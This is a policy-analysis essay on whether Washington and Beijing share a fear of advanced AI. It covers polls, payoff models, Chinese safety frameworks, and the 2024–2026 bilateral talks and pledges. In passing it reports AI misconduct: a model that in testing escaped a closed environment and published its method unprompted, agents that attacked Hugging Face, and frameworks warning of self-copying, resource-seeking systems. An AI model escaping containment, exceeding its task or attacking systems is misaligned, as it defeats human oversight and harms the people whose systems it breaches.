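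People can worry about AI without fearing catastrophe. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57 per cent rated them high. When Pew asked that group why, they most often mentioned a loss of human skills and connections, a concern that gives Washington nothing to negotiate about with Beijing.

Gallup's question from the spring of 2025 is more useful because it asked people to choose. Of 3,128 adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. People might well answer differently if they were told that slower development would let China pull ahead. All three polls also predate the attack on Hugging Face.

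The White House kept opposing regulation for another year despite public opinion on this scale. Public opinion probably matters more through elections. AI was a major issue in the 2026 campaign, and Trump softened his position within a week of losing. But voters had many other grievances, including the war with Iran, and much of their anger about AI concerned the data centres spreading through small towns. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by moving a data centre, without doing anything about the risk of losing control of AI.

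### Fearing the technology and fearing the rival

A government's fear of a Chinese lead in AI can cancel the effect of its fear of AI itself. Suppose that each side in the earlier payoff example expects to lose *d* in a disaster, and a further *r* from falling behind if it holds back while its rival races. Each side will then hold back only if the probability *p* that its rival also does so is at least (1 + *r*)/(*d* + *r*).

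A government that fears AI a good deal (*d* = 4) but does not mind falling behind (*r* = 0) needs only a one-in-four chance of its rival holding back to justify doing the same. The chance it needs rises to one in two if *r* is 2, and to three in four if *r* is 8. So Amodei's warnings could convince everyone in the White House and still not produce restraint, if officials there are even more afraid of losing to China and do not trust China to hold back.

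Both governments may fear falling behind each other. These fears are opposite, though they can look like a shared one, and they give a broker nothing helpful to report. If a European government truthfully told Washington that Beijing feared falling behind, Washington would conclude that Beijing was likely to race and would lower its estimate of *p*. Washington would raise its estimate if the broker reported instead that Beijing feared a loss of control.

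Rivals can sometimes reach an agreement even when each fears the other's lead rather than a common danger. The Soviet Union and the United States each worried about falling behind in missiles, and in the 1970s they agreed on limits that left neither behind. Such an agreement requires both sides to accept rough parity and to have a way to check that the other is not cheating. But Trump has said that he wants to keep the United States ahead, and Amodei's plan also depends on a lead. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also called AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

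Acting on the fear of China could also increase the danger from AI. Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety to catch up.

The two fears are hard to tell apart from outside because they often lead to the same policy. Officials who fear China and officials who fear AI would both guard the most powerful models against theft and keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. They would disagree about a precaution that made Americans safer from their own AI but narrowed the lead over China. The temporary ban on Anthropic's model comes closest to such a precaution, and Trump presented it as proof that he was the only guardrail AI needed.

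## What Beijing fears from advanced AI, and where the two fears meet

Chinese leaders talk about AI more consistently than Trump does, but their actual views are no easier to determine. China has no election campaigns or hostile press to expose disagreements among them, and they direct much of their talk about AI at foreign governments. Rules and plans for Chinese companies and officials are better evidence of what the leaders believe, because Beijing gains little abroad from a technical standard that exaggerates a danger.

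### What Xi Jinping has said

In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted it to be safe, reliable and controllable, with systems to monitor it, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The speech is better evidence of what Beijing fears than most of his speeches because he was speaking to colleagues, although the state press published a summary.

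When addressing wider audiences, he tended to stress AI's benefits. In a greeting to an industry fair in Chongqing that September, he said AI should be an international public good, according to China Daily. A warning about catastrophe would have been out of place there, so its absence means little.

Xi went further in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the published speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. The second of his four main points was about safety. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" and wanted governments to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control at all times. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text also refers to the early-warning and emergency systems he had mentioned to the Politburo.

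A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, run by a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy, points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The contributor saw Xi's explicit reference to "loss of control" (失控) in the Shanghai speech as new. The phrase probably meant AI systems that run amok.

Xi also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, or putting one country's security above that of others, according to the summary in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not name the United States, but its chip controls are the obvious target. So in the same passage he described a danger that both countries face and accused the United States of using security as an excuse.

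### The rules behind the speeches

China's main official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, published in September 2024. Most of it concerns familiar problems, such as biased or unreliable models and leaked data. But it also warns that AI could help people without expert training to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. American researchers use the term "loss of control" for almost the same danger.

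TC260's September 2025 revision of the framework made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and added a way of grading risks. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the framework also has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ or more computing operations. South Korean rules use a similar threshold.

The framework is guidance, not law, so it is limited as evidence. It shows what Chinese officials worry about, but not what they would give up to prevent it. The temporary ban on one of Anthropic's models is at least some evidence of what the American side would give up, and the framework contains nothing comparable.

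China's national emergency plan may be better evidence of what Beijing fears from AI than more conspicuous documents are. In February 2025 China revised the plan and listed AI safety among the hazards to prepare for, along with earthquakes and epidemics. The plan is for officials who would have to deal with a disaster inside China, so the leadership can evidently imagine AI causing one there.

By contrast, the Global AI Governance Action Plan was for a foreign audience. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published his own plan, which was about winning a race. Li's plan was about spreading the benefits of AI, and most of its 13 points concern innovation, infrastructure, industrial uses of AI and help for poorer countries. Its passage on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and shared responses to emergencies. Neither plan put loss of control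 near the top of its priorities.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison of the two countries' documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and had researchers read them line by line in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They rated the overlap on each danger as strong, moderate or weak.

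In one comparison, Chinese and American concerns overlapped strongly on only two risks, that users know too little about how a system works and that the system is unreliable. Neither would quickly bring rivals to negotiate. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Chinese side showed some concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but Americans discussed these much more. A 2024 draft of one Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the mention.

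The study is already dated because it predates both versions of the framework, which name these dangers plainly, and draws much of its American evidence from the executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. If someone repeated it now, they would probably find more concern about catastrophe in the Chinese documents and less in the American ones. The ratings also rest on the researchers' judgment, since they did not formally measure how often two readers agreed.

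### Is Beijing mainly protecting the Party?

Kevin Allison, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, doubts that these texts point to a common danger. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of forecasts CEPA published before the September summit, he argues that the two sides define "risk" differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Communist Party. He expected at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks from the summit.

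China's binding rules support his view. Since 2021 its regulations on recommendation algorithms have singled out services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 rules for public chatbots require their output to reflect "core socialist values", and the TC260 standard that puts those rules into practice lists incitement to subvert the state in its first category of risk. Even non-political dangers can be handled as censorship matters. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a test by a state-linked think tank that grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. The test checked whether the model produced forbidden text, whereas American evaluators check whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with an internet search.

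However, censorship cannot explain the whole framework. It also covers systems that copy themselves and seize resources, which would be dangerous even if they never produced politically sensitive text. TC260 would have had no need to mention such systems if its only aim had been to control what chatbots say, and it gave them more prominence in the revision.

Protecting the Party is compatible with preventing a loss of control over AI. A party that insists on controlling everything has an unusually strong reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Soviet leaders also put their party's survival first, yet Brezhnev trembled at the button in a nuclear exercise. Judging by which rules Beijing has made compulsory, Allison is probably right that it puts protecting the Party first, but that doesn't rule out other, shared fears. Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow writing in the same collection, accepts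 that the two countries define safety differently but still finds common ground in the problem of controlling AI.

Allison's point matters more for the terms Beijing would accept. A party that controls information closely may find it hard to tell foreigners about a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory, even one that frightens it.

### Scientists, companies and the public

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have warned of catastrophe from AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that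 no AI system should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators.

People who attend such meetings are not a random sample of Chinese scientists, but some company leaders have also begun to discuss AI safety. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, have spoken publicly about preparing for AI that matches human abilities, including evaluating its safety. According to GCSP, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release.

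Others put progress first. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He thought regulation should make AI trustworthy without holding it back "because of one concern or another". Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, but his priorities are in the same order as in Xi's Shanghai speech, which dealt with innovation before safety.

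Surveys of Chinese experts are scarce. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, those who had studied in China expected human-level AI in about 28 years, while those who had studied in the United States expected it in about 76. These forecasts don't measure fear, and progress over the last few years has made both obsolete.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. The question did not ask about catastrophe, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot while worrying about a far more powerful system. Still, the survey suggests that Xi is under much less public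 pressure than Trump to do something about AI.

### How Beijing read the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked American laboratories to slow down, but he also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing answered within two days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony", and remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

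The *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China but acknowledged that it could pass for a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

On the same day, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese report, he objected to people spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). A reporter had asked him about American executives, one of whom had described a Chinese lead in AI as a threat to the United States, so Guo may well have been rejecting talk of a Chinese threat rather than talk of dangerous AI. The Chinese headline refers to "AI threat narratives",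 which could mean either. An American official who read only the English report could easily conclude that Beijing was dismissing the danger from AI, much as Trump did that day with the word "hoax".

Chinese commentators concentrated on motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times* that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the article that quotes him, cites a Stanford estimate that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 per cent. On this view, Amodei and the American politicians who opposed any pause were on the same side, since both wanted to stay ahead of China.

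The timing fits that suspicion, but it also fits the American explanation. The Chinese models were catching up in the same summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so an executive who feared either China or AI would have spoken up in September. Altman and Amodei said they were slowing some of their own work. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) granted that there are legitimate safety concerns, but answered that the same companies were adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

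Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, gave the most detailed account of the supposed trap. It likened the proposal to the Feast at Hongmen, a banquet in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. If China agreed to a joint slowdown, it would probably have to accept model tests, monitoring of its computing power and outside verification, all based on American industry standards. If it declined, Washington could accuse it of refusing responsibility for the world's safety.

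A slowdown by American companies alone would have suited China well. The critics objected to the chip controls that came with it and the expectation that China would eventually have to slow down too. Their reaction is therefore poor evidence that Beijing does not fear AI. Xiao Qian, for example, wrote on 3 September that both governments were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Eleven days later, according to Stan, she reminded *Global Times* readers that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

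### How a slowdown could fix China in second place

The details of a slowdown matter a great deal to the country that is behind. Suppose the best American models improve by 10 units a year and the best Chinese ones by 12, and the Americans start 6 units ahead. China would catch up in three years, or in six if both sides halved their pace.

Now suppose an agreement holds both sides to 5 units a year. The gap stays at 6 units for as long as the agreement lasts, but it grows when measured in time. At 10 units a year, a gap of 6 means that Chinese models match what the Americans had about seven months earlier. At 5 units a year, that lag is more than fourteen months. If export controls keep China from reaching even the permitted pace, it falls further behind.

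A limit on how capable models may become would let China catch up, because the Americans would reach it first and have to wait. Huxiu says that Amodei compared his proposed speed limit to the American–Soviet talks on strategic arms, but those talks limited the number of missile launchers, which allowed rough parity. A speed limit preserves whatever lead exists when it takes effect. China objected to the test ban in 1963 for a similar reason, and the Soviet Union had earlier objected to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

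Washington would find it hard to offer a limit on capability. It would have to give up its lead, which Trump has said he will not do, and agree with Beijing on how to measure capability.

### The two capitals compared

The table below compares the dangers that officials in the two capitals talk about. The rankings are judgments based on the speeches, rules and actions described in this section and the previous one.

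| Danger | Officially named, and how high it ranks in Washington | Officially named, and how high it ranks in Beijing | Who gets the blame | Does each side believe the other fears it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, but well below losing to China; Trump has called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax | Yes, by Xi and in the framework, but below development | The technology and its developers; Chinese media add the American race to win | Mostly not |
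| Biological or chemical weapons made with AI | Yes, high | Yes, in the framework, but less prominent than in Washington | Terrorists and criminals | Probably |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, high | Yes, high | Criminals, but also each other | Yes, but each sees the other as an attacker |
| Accidents with military AI | Yes, moderate | Yes, moderate | The technology, or a misread signal | To some extent, since both leaders have endorsed human involvement |
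| AI that sways public opinion | Companies and researchers mention it more than the White House does | Yes, very high | Users, companies and hostile foreigners | Washington knows that Beijing fears it, but sees this as censorship |
| Falling behind the rival | Yes, highest | Yes, as a complaint about American containment | Each other | Yes, which makes both more likely to race |

GCSP is more hopeful. It lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control as four risks that "nobody disputes", though it also calls loss of control the most debated. The overlap is real, but two governments can list the same danger and mean different things by it. Manipulation is the clearest case. American researchers worry that AI could deceive voters, while Chinese regulators worry that it could mobilise citizens against the Party. An agreement to prevent "manipulation"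 might therefore oblige Washington to help Beijing with censorship.

Terrorist misuse is the most promising risk in the table for cooperation, because neither capital has to blame the other for it. Xiao also considers it the clearest early opportunity. The Shanghai conference chair's statement called for joint work against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks.

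Cyberattacks are a harder subject for cooperation than they first appear, because China and the United States may be each other's attackers. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, officials in both countries warned that AI could harm cybersecurity. A Chinese standard mentions AI that writes malicious software, and Biden's executive order mentions AI that could carry out cyber operations on its own. But American officials also worried about helping an adversary improve its cyberattacks. Elly Rostoum, a third contributor to the collection by Lewis and colleagues, sees little appetite on either side for working together on cybersecurity. She thinks the deal the two countries made in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other has lost most of whatever force it had.

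### Why fear of AI is harder to share than fear of nuclear war

By the time Khrushchev and Kennedy wrote to each other about the knot of war, everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima. AI has caused no comparable disaster. Several of the 43 studies Hatz reviews give this as a reason governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about those of the bomb after 1945.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest event so far to an AI catastrophe, and people can still disagree about what it proved. Amodei took it as a warning of something far worse. Xiao stresses that an open-source model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped contain the OpenAI agent. That could support cooperation, open models or simply confidence that defenders will cope.

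But Hiroshima had a limited effect on diplomacy. The Baruch Plan failed within about a year of the bombing, and the first test ban took 18 years. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A shocking AI accident might therefore frighten both governments and still leave them unable to agree, especially if one was far ahead.

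Governments also disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. During the Cold War, they didn't know whether war would come, but they could count warheads and estimate how many people would die, as Strath did for Britain. With AI, experts disagree about whether a system could escape control and what it would do if it did.

Suppose that both governments put the harm from a loss of control at 100 units. One thinks there is a 4 per cent chance of it if either side races, so its expected loss, *d*, is 4. By the earlier 1/*d* rule, it will hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that its rival will too. The other puts the risk at 0.5 per cent, so its expected loss is 0.5 and it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. The two governments dread the same outcome equally, but one has no reason to hold back. A broker who told them only that both were horrified by the idea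 would mislead them, even though the statement was true, and would do better to find out why their estimates differ.

AI can also do great harm without an enemy. A nuclear attack requires somebody to order it, and each superpower could threaten that person with retaliation. An AI disaster might begin with a faulty instruction in a company's own laboratory. This should make the fear easier to share, because neither government needs to accuse the other. But the victim may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, and its fear of the technology could then become fear of its rival. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a government could mistake a false alarm or an unintended cyberattack by an AI system for a hostile act and retaliate.

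Finally, AI is far more useful than a nuclear weapon. A country that stopped testing bombs lost little besides some military knowledge, but one that holds back AI may lose medicines, productivity and military power, which is Gao Wen's point about development. The same systems can also help with safety, for example by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. Siddiqui and colleagues rate this as an area of strong agreement between the two countries, more so than any catastrophic risk. So both governments can tell themselves that building better AI is a precaution.

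### A danger that would hurt both sides

Those who believe in a shared fear of AI can answer that none of this matters much if the danger is real, because a system that nobody controls would harm both countries whoever built it. Chinese state media have made this argument. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argues that declaring a winner in AI would clearly not make the risks any less real. Otto makes a similar point from Washington. She expects that either country would frantically try to stop an AI that began to improve itself and went catastrophically wrong.

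Otto is probably right, but she describes what governments would do once they had seen the disaster begin, and brokers need them to fear it before then. It also matters whose system each government expects to fail. Washington may trust American companies more than Chinese ones, and Beijing may think the opposite. Each would then fear that the other side would lose control of its AI, and conclude that it should develop advanced AI first.

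In the payoff example, this belief cancels the effect of fear. Suppose each side thinks disaster will follow only if its rival races. A then loses *d* whenever B races, whatever A does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 − *d* by racing and 1 − *d* by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, however large *d* is. This is why the strict definition of a shared fear requires each side to think its own conduct could cause the outcome, a belief Mao did not hold in 1958.

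Beijing seems to meet that condition better than Mao did. TC260 wrote its warnings about uncontrollable systems for Chinese developers, and the emergency plan prepares Chinese officials for accidents at home. Americans have an even clearer reason to worry about their own systems, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Some members of Congress and the heads of several AI companies have drawn that conclusion, but the White House has been slow to do so.

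Neither government readily believes that the other has such worries. Trump has wrongly claimed that China has no restrictions on AI, and Chinese newspapers treat American warnings as a cover for containing China. The fear of losing control of AI may therefore be shared, at least among some officials and scientists in both countries, but it is not yet known to be shared. Beijing could help change this by saying publicly what it wants from the official talks. Xiao, who wants the talks to succeed, complained in early September that it had not done so and had left Washington to propose much of the agenda.

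## The US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at a summit in California six months earlier.

### Geneva, May 2024

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, with support from the country's technology and industry ministries and agencies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington saw the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate change had done.

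The two governments also had different agendas, which reflected their fears of each other. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Each government published its own account of the talks, and neither announced an agreement.

After Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing that August, the Chinese press release indicated there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round never took place. Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

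### Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

Biden and Xi reached one agreement about AI in that period. On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. Sullivan recalled that it took more than a year to negotiate, which is surprising because neither country had proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

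The sentence reflected an old fear of accidental nuclear war. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted a computer's report of an American attack, and an automatic system might not have. The American and Chinese governments both dreaded such a war, and either could have started one by trusting its own machines too much, so this case meets the strict definition of a shared fear far better than anything at Geneva.

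But the Lima agreement provided for no inspections and left both sides free to use AI to analyse warnings of an attack or advise the person deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the AI's advice. The agreement is good evidence that a shared fear of nuclear war can still produce an agreement, but it does little to show that the two governments fear advanced AI.

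### Claude Mythos and the runaway agents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave selected companies access so that they could fix their software before other developers had equally capable models. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them.

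Mythos mainly raised the fear of misuse, because a criminal group with such a model could break into systems that only experts could have attacked before. Anthropic also described a small loss of control. In a test, a researcher told an early version to try to break out of a closed computing environment. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July was more serious because the target was a real company. Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, so they had reason to worry about its security too. In September, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

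The admission was important because the official who leads the talks with China was naming an American company as the source of a danger he wanted to discuss with Beijing. This partly meets the strict definition of a shared fear, but he was blaming one company's managers, and Washington does not need China's help to deal with them.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Mythos may well be the reason the leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, but it cannot be the reason they met. Trump had announced his visit to China the previous autumn, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model.

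According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention terrorists or criminals.

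China had a practical reason to be wary of Bessent's protocol. China's leading developers let anyone download many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. A rule that kept powerful models away from non-state actors would therefore restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, even if its wording were the same for both. The 1963 test ban also had unequal effects despite its uniform wording.

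The dialogue took four months to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Meanwhile, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, during a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Both countries signed the meeting's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

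### AI on the agenda of the trade talks

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy. A trade truce due to expire on 10 November was at the top of their agenda, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The US also wanted more Chinese rare-earth magnets.

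China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first within the two countries' regular trade consultations. The Americans had sent security officials to a specialised meeting in Geneva. This time they put their treasury secretary in charge and added AI to a negotiation about tariffs, an approach much closer to Beijing's in 2024.

Bessent gave fear as a reason for the talks. In an interview with Axios on 17 September, as summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha, he was willing to discuss shared risks even though the administration refused to slow down AI. After the New York meeting, he told CNBC he hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state actors.

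The trade truce is another possible explanation. Both governments wanted to extend it, and a dialogue on AI was an easy way to show that relations were improving. Guo came close to saying this on 28 September, when he called exchanges on AI "integral" to a stable relationship with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). He also repeated the position Chinese officials had taken in Geneva, that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

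Both explanations are probably partly right, and nothing that has happened so far distinguishes between them. The case for a shared fear would be much stronger if the trade talks broke down and the AI talks continued.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua, Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. He also said each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other, probably a reference to American chip controls. Xinhua also reported that Trump called AI a matter of humanity's future and wanted to keep talking. The same day, Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI alone. The two positions are consistent if he expected the talks to change nothing.

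### Two texts and two names

The White House published its account of the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts agree on the substance, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Neither text names a particular danger or commits anyone to limit anything.

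The new body is called the Super Intelligence Dialogue in the American text and the China–U.S. AI Dialogue in the Chinese text. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese government continued to use "AI". In its report on the leaders' next meeting, in November, Xinhua used the Chinese word for superintelligence when paraphrasing Trump and the usual word for AI when paraphrasing Xi.

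Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI, while AI researchers use it for a system that far surpasses human ability. The choice of word is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause confusion over the incident channel. An official who took "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might decide that an attack by ordinary software agents did not qualify.

The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which was to happen "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

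### What the November round was supposed to settle

Chinese negotiators left the details for November because they had so little time in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side and lists three subjects:

- The two sides would discuss how to classify risks, including which situations count as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
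- They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if it fails to report one.
- They would place AI governance in a broader framework in which more countries have a say.

Bessent's plans overlapped with the first two. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

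Nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

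### Did the November round take place?

By early December neither government had announced that the next dialogue had taken place. The most likely occasion was the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, and Xinhua lists He Lifeng among those who joined Xi's meeting with Trump on 19 November, but it mentions no separate session on AI. Five days later, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next dialogue in a picture caption as planned for November.

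The two men may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen and counted that as the exchange, or the round may have been delayed. If the round took place, nobody has published its participants or result.

Other disputes could easily crowd AI out of the talks. Xinhua reported that in a video call on 6 November, Bessent, Greer and He discussed the results of the earlier summits and the Chinese side protested about new American trade restrictions, but its report did not mention AI.

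Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. Neither government has publicly promised an AI agreement at the summit.

### The pledge on military decisions

Bessent is the only source for the most specific reported result of the Shenzhen summit. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

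These are different promises. If humans must take part in every military decision, an army cannot let a drone choose its own target. If they must take part only in launching a major operation, an officer could approve an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for hours.

In the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account contains nothing about military decisions or a joint pledge. In November 2024, by contrast, the Chinese government itself published the sentence on nuclear weapons.

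Beijing may have accepted the military pledge but preferred not to publicise it. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into something firmer. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because Trump's account was also vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC News on the day of the meeting that both leaders favoured guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When the reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026). As late as 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

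If the pledge is real, it extends the Lima sentence from nuclear weapons to other forces and comes from the same fear of accidental war. It would also be harder to keep because, while nobody gains from letting a machine start a nuclear war, drones that react faster than a human can approve each shot might help an army win a battle.

### How an incident channel could help or mislead

Suppose AI agents from an American company break into Chinese computers, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack ordered by Washington are equally likely. The chance that Washington will send a warning is 80 per cent if the break-in is an accident, but only 10 per cent if it is an attack, because a warning would alert the victim.

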